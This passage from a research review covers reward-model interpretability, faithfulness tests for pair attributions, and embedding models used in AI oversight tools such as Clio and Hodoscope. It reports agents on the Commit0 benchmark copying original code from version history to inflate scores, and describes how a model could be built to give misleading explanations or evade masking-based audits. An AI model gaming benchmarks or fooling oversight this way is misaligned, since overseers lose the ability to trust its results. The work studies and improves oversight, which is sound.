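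The researchers compared the models' rankings with human judgments from a website where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with one another. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it 320th on average. The visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203 out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it at 6,591. Some disagreement is to be expected because the visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not, but these differences don't easily explain the gap of more than 6,000 places for "Black people".

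Common words also tended to score higher. For the "greatest" prompt, this held in eight of the ten models, and in five after the analysis controlled for how positive the words were. This is only a correlation, and common words may score higher because they make more natural answers.

The main limitation is that the responses are short. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer ones, using gradients to choose which tokens to swap. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", one search found an ungrammatical string about authentic love and beautiful imperfections that scored 9.68. The same method found strings of code fragments that scored below −16. Few people would consider the first string a good answer, so its high score points to an error that ordinary response pairs would not expose.

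### The influence of the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could come from the preference data, the training method or the language model the developer started from (the base model). In the 2025 search, reward models with similar benchmark ranks had similar token rankings, and sharing a base model made those rankings slightly more similar. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated the base model's role experimentally in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

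They first observed ten existing reward models on 54 prompts, using two word lists that psychologists had compiled. One list covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals), with words such as "success" and "skills". The other covers communion (relationships), with words such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did on prompts asking for the greatest thing, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on prompts asking for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

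The researchers then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, using the same 77,000 preferences and settings for both. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. The remaining gap must therefore come from the base models, which already differed in the same way before reward training. Llama gave higher probability to agency words, and Gemma to communion words. With a second dataset, it took around 100,000 preferences to reduce the gap substantially.

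More data does not always close the gap. A pair of reward models from another developer still had a clear gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's abilities. The experiment covers only one contrast in values, and the models trained for it had just 2 to 3 billion parameters.

The base model may influence judgments of style too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour texts written by their own base model. This finding is observational, but the quality of the texts alone cannot explain it, because different reward models scored the same texts.

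### From preset attributes to tested reasons

One-word answers have no tone, structure or argument, so researchers test these qualities by counterfactual rewriting. A language model changes one quality of a full response and leaves the rest as it is, and the reward model then scores the new version.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for explaining a reward model's preferences by rewriting the responses it compares. The method uses 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each one, GPT-4o marks the relevant words in a pair of responses, then rewrites the higher-scoring response to be worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one to be better. A rewrite that reverses the model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual.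 In an example about advice on school exams, making the higher-scoring response vague lowered its reward but did not change which response won, while making it encourage cheating reversed the preference.

Whether a rewrite reverses the preference depends on the original reward margin as well as the attribute. Lowering the preferred response's reward by 2 changes the winner if the margin was 1, but not if it was 3. The change in reward is therefore more informative than the preference label. Jiang and colleagues used three small reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. They also used a fixed list of attributes, which cannot reveal preferences involving attributes that are not on it.

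*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and proposes, in its own words, why one scored higher, for example "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." Each reason must pass two tests. Adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response must raise that response's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response must lower that response's reward.

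One example compared two responses to the question "Why can cattle fly?" The higher-scoring response began with a direct denial, while the lower-scoring one described cattle at length and confusingly referred to their wings. Two edits supported the opening denial as a reason for the difference in scores. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring response raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving the denial to the end of the higher-scoring response lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75.

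The researchers also used the tests to train the explainer. They first trained it to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. It then generated several reasons for each new pair of responses, and they trained it to prefer those that passed both tests over those that failed. They evaluated it on 300 unseen pairs, generating three reasons for each. The table shows the percentage of these reasons that passed both tests, using the best of three explainers for each reward model.

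| Target reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21 | 36 | 48 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 23 | 35 | 41 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19 | 38 | 45 |

On FsfairX, the same explainer had passed only 32 percent of the time after the imitation stage, so most of its advantage came from the reward model's feedback. Preset attributes did poorly partly because they often failed to distinguish the two responses. A language model judge scored them 0.69 out of 2 for how well they distinguished the responses, compared with 1.64 for the trained explainer's reasons.

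Even so, more than half of the trained explainer's reasons failed, although most of them probably sounded convincing. A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any change in the right direction counts, however small, and a rewrite can alter more than the stated behaviour. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" made a confused response more direct, but it also gave it a clear and correct answer, and either change may have raised the reward. Two language models gave the rewrites average marks above 9 out of 10 for making only the intended change, which suggests this problem is limited but does not rule it out.

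### Using the reasons to reduce bias

A reason that passes may describe a sensible preference or a bias. He et al. examined 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and identified six behaviours that can raise the reward without improving the answer. These include padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details and adding precise-looking confidence levels.

To correct such biases, the researchers took pairs of responses that people had already compared. They left the preferred response unchanged and wrote one of the behaviours into the other, discarding cases in which the preferred response was no longer clearly better. Further training on these pairs taught the reward model to keep choosing the better response despite the superficial appeal of the other. As a control, they trained a second copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The results on RewardHackBench, which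 tests whether such tricks mislead a reward model, were as follows (higher is better):

| Target reward model | Original | With ordinary data | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone accounts for more than half of each gain. On a second bias benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data made a larger difference for two of the models. FsfairX rose from 62.6 to 70.4 with the targeted data and to 65.1 with ordinary data, while RM-Mistral-7B rose from 69.0 to 74.5 and 70.1, respectively. Skywork barely changed. Scores on a test of general judgment rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork.

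This experiment intervenes on the reward model itself and provides the most practical evidence that the stated reasons capture something real. However, the benchmarks measure only the reward model's choices, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with it.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze a range of reward models and trained probes on the final vector h to predict six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A version of the General Preference Model, the bilinear model described earlier, built on Llama 3.1 had the best average accuracy, 79.6 percent, on the easier version of the test, which used two labels per property.

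Llama 3.1 itself reached 75.2 percent without training as a reward model, so most of the information the probes found was present before the model learned any preferences. Harmlessness was the main exception, where the figure rose from 80.4 percent before preference training to 90.9 percent after.

Probes can show what information a vector contains, but the reward may not use that information. A scalar reward depends on h only through w · h, so information in directions at right angles to w has no effect on the score. A probe for verbosity could therefore be highly accurate even if verbosity did not influence the reward. The same objection applies to a second method from Huo and colleagues, which measures how close a response's vector is to typical vectors for each property and treats closeness as a sign that the model relies on that property. Still, the distances were useful as a measure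 of confidence in the reward, and using them in training raised a language model's win rate on a chat benchmark by 5.2 points.

Sparse autoencoders fit scalar reward models well. In a retriever, explaining the score takes a matrix of feature pairs, but here a list is enough:

r ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ) + constant

In this formula, zᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Each feature raises or lowers the reward by its activation times its alignment with w. If the autoencoder is applied to an earlier layer, the formula leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature. Nadaf includes this analysis in the *reward-lens* software but proposes the experiment as future work. He and colleagues cite two other studies, one of them on safety, that used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in reward models.

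### Does the prompt change what a word is worth?

Several recent studies attribute a reward to single tokens of the response, mainly to give a language model more detailed feedback during training. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Shapley values, and *Grad2Reward* (2026) multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of a language model's verdict. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) measures each token's effect relative to a padding token. All three produce first-order attributions, so they don't show which word in the prompt made a word in the response valuable. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured interactions between prompt tokens and response tokens in a reward model.

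In the closest work, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced each whole prompt with the same instruction, such as "Please respond," and scored the responses again. With the real prompts, the models' average scores for each prompt's responses correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Much of the models' ability to identify which prompts received good answers therefore depends on the real prompt. But the fixed instruction removes both the fit between prompt and response and the part of the score that depends on the prompt alone, so the drop in correlation doesn't show how much each contributes.

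The one-word search comes closer to a token interaction than it may seem. Christian and colleagues also ran it with two prompts that differ in a single word, one asking for the best thing ever and the other for the worst. For a response token t and a reference token t₀, the interaction with this change is

[r(best, t) − r(worst, t)] − [r(best, t₀) − r(worst, t₀)]

The second bracket is the same for every t, so ranking tokens by their score as the best thing minus their score as the worst also ranks them by their interaction with that one word of the prompt. Many tokens scored low on both prompts, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. If scores depended only on how well an answer fits the question, a high score on one prompt should generally mean a low score on the other. For those tokens, much of the reward seems to come from the response regardless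 of the question.

The same calculation would work for full responses. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the response about cattle raised its reward by 2.73 when the question was "Why can cattle fly?" Two more runs would score both versions with "fly" changed to "walk" in the question. If the sentence still added about 2.7, that would mean the reward model rewards a firm opening whatever the question, whereas no gain or a lower reward would mean the sentence's effect depends on the word "fly".

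## How reliable are these explanations?

An explanation is faithful if it predicts what the model does when someone changes the inputs or parts of the network. An explanation can be complete, meaning that its values add up exactly to the score, without being faithful. For example, dividing the score evenly among all cells of a matrix would be complete but would explain nothing. Möller and colleagues nevertheless treat completeness as evidence of faithfulness. They call their attributions "provably correct" because the matrix adds up exactly to the score, and they conclude that the attributions faithfully show what is important to the model's output.

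### A matrix that adds up but mispredicts

Suppose an encoder turns each text into a single number, with 1 for "bad" and "not good", −1 for "good", and 0 for "not" alone or an empty text. For the words "not" and "good", this number is g = 2nw − w, where n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 if "good" is present and 0 otherwise. The score for "not good" and "bad" is the product of their numbers, 1 × 1 = 1. If the reference is an empty text, all reference terms are zero.

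On the straight path from the empty text to "not good", n and w rise together from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to n is 2w, which averages 1. The derivative with respect to w is 2n − 1, which averages 0. Integrated Jacobians therefore assign 1 to the pair "not" and "bad", and 0 to the pair "good" and "bad". These values add up to the score, but they don't predict what happens when someone deletes a word:

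| Deleted word | Score predicted from the matrix | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | −1 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 |

The model uses "good" even though the word's value is 0. "Good" lowers the score by 1 when "not" is absent and raises it by 1 when "not" is present, and these effects average out to zero. If "bad" stays in place, Shapley values for the other two words are also 1 and 0. Both methods work as defined, so the mistake is reading a cell as the effect of deleting a word. Nadaf found a similar conflict in reward models, but for the contributions of sublayers rather than tokens.

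### Three tests of faithfulness

Insertion and deletion tests check whether an explanation finds the tokens that matter. In the first-order version, one removes the most important tokens first and records how fast the score falls, or adds them first to an empty input and records how fast it rises. Baniecki and colleagues extended this to pairs. Their explanation predicts a score for any set of visible tokens by adding up the constant, the single effects and the pair effects within that set. For each size k, they look for the set Mₖ⁺ with the highest predicted score and the set Mₖ⁻ with the lowest. They then run the model on both and add up the differences between the actual scores:

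Σₖ [v(Mₖ⁺) − v(Mₖ⁻)]

A random explanation scores 0, and higher is better. Trying every set would take too long, so a greedy search builds each set one token at a time. This means that either the search or the explanation can cause a low score.

The rank correlation test is less selective. It draws 1,000 random masks, runs the model on each masked input, and compares the order of the actual scores with the order the explanation predicts. Because it compares ranks, the test can include methods whose values are not on the same scale as the score.

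The pointing game compares an explanation with what a person would expect. Both earlier measures of how well CLIP connects words with objects are versions of it. Baniecki and colleagues use images made of four pictures and measure the share of interaction strength that has the expected sign. Moeller and colleagues measure the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box around an object, and how often the patch with the highest attribution lies inside that box.

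Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the chance level for their version, which is what an explanation would score if it spread positive values evenly over the four pictures. But if the signs were random, half of the values would have the expected sign, and the score would be 0.5. A score of 0.4 is therefore not clearly better than chance.

### What the comparisons found

Baniecki and colleagues call integrated Jacobians XCLIP in their 2025 paper and exCLIP in their 2026 paper. The table shows pointing-game results with four named objects. Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heat map for CLIP, and the attention map, which uses the model's attention weights, are both first-order methods. The versions marked "meta" recompute these maps with different caption words hidden.

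| Method | CLIP, 49 patches (2025) | CLIP, 196 patches (2025) | CLIP, 196 patches (2026) | MetaCLIP-2, a larger model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.37 | 0.42 | – | – |
| FIxLIP | 0.81–0.86 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Meta-Grad-ECLIP | – | – | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Meta-attention | – | – | 0.90 | 0.86 |

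The first-order methods score low largely because of their format. A heat map for the whole caption gives every word the same values. If the values are all positive and the caption names all four objects, each patch is right for one word and wrong for three, so the result is exactly 0.25 whatever the map looks like. The comparison confirms that such a map can't show which word goes with which picture, but it doesn't show that the map is wrong about which regions matter.

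The ranking of the pair methods is less stable. Integrated Jacobians had the best result on the smaller CLIP model with four objects, but with one object they scored only 0.73, against 0.78 to 0.83 for FIxLIP. In Baniecki and colleagues' May 2026 tests, meta-attributions improved on every first-order method they were built on. With four objects, meta-attention beat integrated Jacobians on CLIP and matched them on MetaCLIP-2. The 2026 paper used different objects from the 2025 one, so small differences between the columns mean little.

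Integrated Jacobians did poorly in the 2025 paper's insertion and deletion test, which used 1,000 image–caption pairs from COCO and the CLIP model with 49 patches. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the matrix omitting the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the same input. This is plausible, because the test hides tokens in both the image and the caption, which changes all of these effects, and it requires a method to weigh words against patches. The pointing game counts only word–patch pairs, so omitting the other effects doesn't lower a method's score there. The matrix can therefore be good at showing which patch the model matched with a word even if it predicts the score of a partly hidden input poorly.

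Moeller and colleagues obtained much better perturbation results for integrated Jacobians with a different test, in which they removed or inserted tokens in only one of the two inputs. The table gives the area under the resulting score curve for a CLIP model trained on LAION and fine-tuned on COCO. InteractionLIME approximates CLIP near the given input with a simpler model, and Interaction-CAM is integrated Jacobians with a single integration step.

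| Test | Integrated Jacobians | InteractionLIME | Interaction-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting patches (lower is better) | 65.9 | 83.4 | 91.4 | 85.0 |
| Inserting patches (higher is better) | 113.4 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 85.2 |
| Deleting words (lower is better) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Inserting words (higher is better) | 9.3 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

Integrated Jacobians were clearly the best method for patches and close to the best for words. Interaction-CAM did worse than a random order in three of the four tests, which suggests that averaging the derivatives along the path is essential. The pointing game gave similar results. With OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, the patch with the highest attribution lay in the correct box in 79.0 percent of cases for integrated Jacobians and 54.6 percent for Interaction-CAM.

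These results do not contradict the 2025 paper. When only one input changes, the explanation does not need to rank words against image patches. The methods compared were also different, since Moeller and colleagues did not include FIxLIP.

### A low score has two readings

The pointing game assumes that the model matches words with objects as people do. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation will score badly. In the earlier example of a caption with the word "doll", CLIP's strongest match was with a patch that read "dollar". The pointing game would count an explanation that correctly showed this match as an error, and would give a higher score to one that wrongly highlighted a doll elsewhere in the picture.

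Both research groups nevertheless use the game to compare explanation methods and to compare models. Moeller and colleagues cite their median share of 72.3 percent for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, against 38.6 percent for Interaction-CAM, as evidence that their method is better. They also compare this share across models to show which one connects words with objects best. Baniecki and colleagues rank explanation methods with the game and then use FIxLIP to compare CLIP with SigLIP-2. They describe SigLIP-2's higher results as a sign that it "can be more faithfully explained", but SigLIP-2 may simply be better at telling objects apart.

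Comparing methods on a single model does not show which is faithful to it, because the method that best matches human expectations may not best match the model. Researchers would have to test faithfulness directly, for instance by covering the racket in a photograph of a tennis match and then covering the court instead. If the score falls more when the court is covered, an explanation that links the word "racket" with the court is faithful.

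A cleaner approach is to train a model on a task where the correct matches are known in advance. Vasileiou and Eberle fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences have in common. Its predictions had a 0.89 rank correlation with the true counts on test data. A correct explanation for this task contains only pairs of identical nouns, so they scored each method by the cosine similarity between its explanations and the correct matrices. BiLRP scored 0.81, compared with 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for multiplying the token embeddings directly.

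This is the strongest evidence that a pair explanation for text can find the right pairs, but the test only covered matching identical nouns, which is much easier than judging meaning. The model's counts were also imperfect, and some of the gap between 0.81 and 1 may exist because BiLRP correctly picked up other clues the model used. The comparison did not include integrated Jacobians or masking methods.

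### Tests that favour the method they resemble

One weakness of all tests that hide tokens is that the model has to score fragments it never saw in training. The rank correlation test also favors FIxLIP, whose values are fitted to predict the model's scores for randomly masked inputs. The test draws new masks from the same distribution and hides tokens in the same way, so it is unsurprising that FIxLIP does better than the methods it was compared with, which reach correlations of only about 0.5.

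Results for different values of p, the probability that a token stays visible, show that an explanation's success depends closely on the test. Each version of FIxLIP beat the competing methods on masks drawn with its own p. In the insertion and deletion test, p = 0.7 was better when at most half of the input was hidden, and p = 0.3 was better when more was hidden. However, explanations fitted with p = 0.7 did much better on heavily masked inputs than explanations fitted with p = 0.3 did on lightly masked ones, which supports a high p for general use.

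The choice of examples also limits what we can conclude. For CLIP, Baniecki and colleagues tested the 1,000 COCO pairs that each model scored highest. The results therefore provide little evidence about how reliable the explanations are for mediocre matches, or for relevant documents that a search system scored low.

Some perturbation tests evaluate individual patches or words rather than pairs. Moeller and colleagues rank single patches or words by their attributions. Vasileiou and Eberle rank the tokens of a text by the totals of their interactions, then add them back one at a time and measure how quickly the embedding approaches that of the full text. BiLRP did best in all their comparisons, but this supports only the totals. The toy encoders for "cheap hotel" and "budget hostel" had different matrices with the same totals, so swapping the matrices would not change the result of such a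 test.

Realistic edits avoid the problem of fragments. In the earlier test, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with another, and the altered captions were still ordinary sentences. Such edits are harder to produce in large numbers than random masks, but they are closer to the changes a user would make.

### Where the errors come from

The choice of reference input can distort an explanation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared two references for integrated gradients on several datasets. Setting all features to zero generally gave worse results than setting each one to its minimum. They note that choosing a suitable reference in advance requires detailed knowledge of the data and the model. For CLIP, Baniecki and colleagues showed that the score of a fully masked input stays about the same for captions of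 different lengths. This rules out one source of distortion for captions, but long documents would need a separate check.

For unmodified models, the size of the reference terms also matters because the matrix omits them. Opitz and colleagues report that approximate integrated Jacobians correlate sufficiently with the exact version. But a correlation stays the same if you add the same amount to every cell or multiply every cell by the same positive number, so it can't show whether the matrix accounts for most of the score.

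Attributing to a deep layer introduces a different error, since each vector there already contains information from its neighbours. A simple baseline from Moeller and colleagues, which multiplies word vectors by patch vectors without using derivatives, illustrates the effect. In OpenAI's CLIP, the strongest patch was inside the correct box in 38.1 percent of cases with vectors from the second-last layer, but only 21.4 percent with vectors from the output layer, probably because information about the object had spread to other patches by then. Integrated Jacobians at the second-last layer located objects far better than this baseline, but they cannot undo the mixing that happens before that layer.

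Masking methods add sampling noise. In the 2025 comparison, FIxLIP used about 2.1 million scores per explanation with Banzhaf weights and about 131,000 with Shapley weights, in similar computing time. The Shapley version still did as well in the pointing game, so noise did not dominate the averages. A single explanation can be less stable than an average over 500 images, but repeating the computation with new masks shows which values change.

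More samples do not help with effects that involve three or more tokens, such as the match between "not good" and "bad". Baniecki and colleagues suspect another such effect in a photograph of a clock, where two patches showing parts of the word "town" on a sign interacted strongly with each other and with "town" in the caption. Methods that apply an attribution method twice also misattribute some pair effects to single features.

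### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a broad class of attribution methods can fail completely at predicting how a model responds to changes. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, have both properties.

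The theorem considers a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that the score rises with a feature or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, or 1 in total. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed this total:

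specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Two conditions have to hold. The reference, or some of the reference data, must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the score be 0 at the reference, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2. By completeness, the attribution is 1. One network's score may rise steadily and still be rising at x = 2. Another's may rise to 3 and be falling when it reaches 1 at x = 2. A small increase in x raises the score in the first network and lowers it in the second, but the attribution is 1 in both.

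### Does the theorem apply to pairs?

Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for attributions to single features, but much of it also applies to integrated Jacobians. When text b is fixed, each row total of the matrix is exactly the integrated gradient of g(a) · (h(b) − h(r′)). This attribution is first-order, complete and linear, so the theorem applies to the row totals if the encoder is flexible enough.

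The same construction works for a matrix with a single cell. Let u be either of the two networks just described, and let the score be u(x) · y, with y = 1 and references of zero. The cell's value is u(2) − u(0) = 1 for both networks, so it can't show whether a small increase in x raises or lowers the similarity. This simple case doesn't cover every pair method, but it shows that moving from features to pairs does not remove the limitation.

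The theorem does not cover word deletion because it applies to inputs that can vary gradually, or at least take more than a few values, and a word in a masking test is either visible or hidden. It also does not cover FIxLIP with Banzhaf weights, which is not complete. However, the "not good" example shows that a complete matrix can also mispredict the effect of deleting words.

The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect or identify the features with the largest effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other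 local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

These experiments weaken the worst-case objection, but they did not involve text or similarity models, and the image tests treated single pixels as features. Most users of a similarity explanation do not want to know the effect of slightly changing one pixel. Integrated Jacobians did much better in perturbation tests on CLIP that removed whole patches, which suggests that attributions can be informative about larger changes.

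*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that failure on simple functions is more surprising, and proves that standard attributions cannot represent even a function with a single group of correlated features. It therefore attributes the score to groups of features. In the earlier example, treating "not good" as one unit gives a single cell of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting the whole phrase. That cell doesn't predict the effect of deleting only "not", and someone still has to decide which words belong together.

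Researchers who develop pair explanations mostly accept the theorem and claim less for their methods. Moeller and colleagues say that their attributions are not guaranteed to be faithful, and urge particular caution in using them to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Opitz and colleagues suggest treating each method as an independent piece of evidence. They note that several kinds of study, including attributions and ranking tests, have found that similarity models pay too little attention to negation. This agreement is a good reason to believe the finding if the methods don't share a source of error.

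Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90 percent sensitivity whether a 5 percent change in the features changes the output by more than 1 percent. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A specific question about text takes far fewer runs. For example, testing whether deleting "not" changes a similarity score takes one more run of one encoder. Attribution is more useful for choosing which of the many possible questions to ask.

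### Random weights and deliberate deception

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. If it doesn't, it mainly reflects the input or the network's architecture. This randomisation check goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues (2018). Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the version that randomises the network from the top layer down. Baniecki and colleagues (2026) cite both the check and the critique. No one seems to have published such a check for pair explanations of a similarity model.

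Comparing the explanation with one from an untrained model would be especially useful for Siamese text encoders, because identical words start with identical vectors even if the weights are random. The matrix for two sentences about coffee would probably link "coffee" with "coffee" before any training. A match between identical words is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about their meaning, although it may still explain the score correctly. Matches between different words, such as "dog" and "Hund", are more informative. The problem is smaller in CLIP because its image and text encoders have different weights.

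Explanations are also open to manipulation. Möller and colleagues warn that someone could produce misleading gradients on purpose. The "not good" encoder shows how this could work. Replacing g = 2nw − w with g = 2n²w − w changes nothing for real texts, because n is always 0 or 1 and so n² = n. But integrated Jacobians also use the values in between, and the matrix changes:

| | Original encoder | Altered encoder |
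|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 1.33 |
| "good" and "bad" | 0 | −0.33 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The two encoders return the same score for every combination of words, but only one matrix shows a conflict between "good" and "bad". Neither a completeness check nor an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the change. A masking method would give both encoders the same explanation, because it only hides or shows whole words. However, a developer could train a model to recognise masked inputs and respond to them differently, without affecting its scores for normal inputs.

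Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. Their theorem doesn't show how easy it would be to train such a model, or that anyone has done so with an embedding model.

### Do the explanations help people?

A faithful explanation is of little use if people misread it, and there is little evidence on how well people understand these explanations. In their 2025 paper, Baniecki and colleagues cite extensive user studies by Liang and colleagues as showing that people need to see pair effects to understand complex models of images and text, but they list the usability of their own explanations as an open question. In their 2026 follow-up, they add that pair effects inevitably demand more mental effort from the reader.

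The closest evidence for retrieval comes from the earlier study in which people used named features to predict a retriever's rankings. That study tested short lists of concepts, and a token matrix with hundreds of cells may be harder to use.

No published study appears to have tested whether a token matrix helps people predict a text encoder's behaviour. Researchers could show two groups the same pairs of texts and their similarity scores, give only one group the matrices, and ask both how a particular edit would change each score. Comparing the groups' accuracy would show how much the matrices help beyond what people can guess from the texts and scores. Including some matrices from a model with random weights would also test whether people can tell a real explanation from one that only looks convincing.

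## How could they be used to audit embedding models in oversight?

AI developers and researchers use embedding models to sort records of AI behaviour that are too numerous for people to read. A wrong similarity score can then determine which records a person sees. Pair explanations could help an auditor find out what the model matches on and whether its users need that kind of match.

### Where oversight relies on embeddings

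The best-documented use of embedding models in oversight is grouping conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that shows how people use the chatbot Claude. A language model first summarises each conversation by answering a question about it, such as what its topic is. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups them around a chosen number of centre points. A language model then names the groups. According to a note on Anthropic's *Clio* page (2024), the system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026.

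In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. An encoder that separated these requests by wording would have scattered them across many harmless-looking clusters. An encoder that grouped conversations by a shared template might have made a class of students with the same assignment look like a network of bots.

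Matching by form is sometimes useful, however. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and that shared structure helped identify them. An auditor therefore has to know which kind of similarity the overseers want before calling a match a flaw.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94 percent of them to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The average accuracy is good, but they warn that Clio can group rare topics poorly and cannot prove a behaviour is absent. Staff review suspicious clusters before acting, which limits the harm from a wrong grouping, but there is no comparable safeguard when a cluster never forms.

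Some errors arise before the embedding model is involved. In 2026, three outside research groups each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations, and saw only the final categories and their percentages. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Explaining the embedding model would not reveal these errors, because the model receives only the summaries.

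Researchers use the same approach for AI agents. *TraceDance* (2026) sorted 20,000 Claude Code and OpenClaw sessions by embedding short descriptions of each one. It used 20 clusters for subject area and 20 for type of task, so a rare activity could go unnoticed in a larger group even if every similarity score were sensible.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses embeddings to look for misbehaviour that nobody has defined in advance. It summarises each action an agent takes, embeds the summaries, and highlights kinds of action that are more common in one group of agents than in others. On the coding benchmark Commit0, it revealed that agents were copying the original code from the project's version history. After the maintainers removed that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

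Without the summaries, actions can cluster by software project instead of by what the agent was doing. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on a reviewer who reads actions in the order the tool suggests. The table shows the average position of the first confirmed misbehaviour in that order.

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
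| With weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, the version without summaries did no better than a random order. This kind of oversight can therefore succeed or fail depending on what the embeddings capture, although the choice of embedding model made little difference here.

Embeddings seem less central to searching transcripts. Keyword search can miss relevant behaviour. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a hacking test in which some agents refused to continue but used no obvious keyword. Docent, a tool for examining agent transcripts, instead has language models judge them against a written description of the behaviour, according to Transluce's *Search and clustering*. Its makers now recommend a different workflow, in which a model reads each transcript separately and a later step clusters the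 results, according to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*.

An embedding search would take less computation than having a model read every transcript, so it could select candidates when a collection is too large for a model to read in full. But retrievers are biased toward short texts and early matches, so the search might miss a refusal in the middle of a long transcript, or return a short transcript that only mentions refusals.

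Embedding models can also be used to remove near-duplicates from training data, for example by embedding every item and dropping one of any two whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues removed candidate explanations with the same meaning before testing the rest and training their explainer on the results. If the encoder mostly ignores negation, such a filter could treat "the agent asked for permission" and "the agent did not ask for permission" as duplicates and delete the rarer one. If the encoder relies too much on wording, the filter would keep many paraphrases of the same example, which would have too much influence on training.

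### Explaining a cluster instead of a pair

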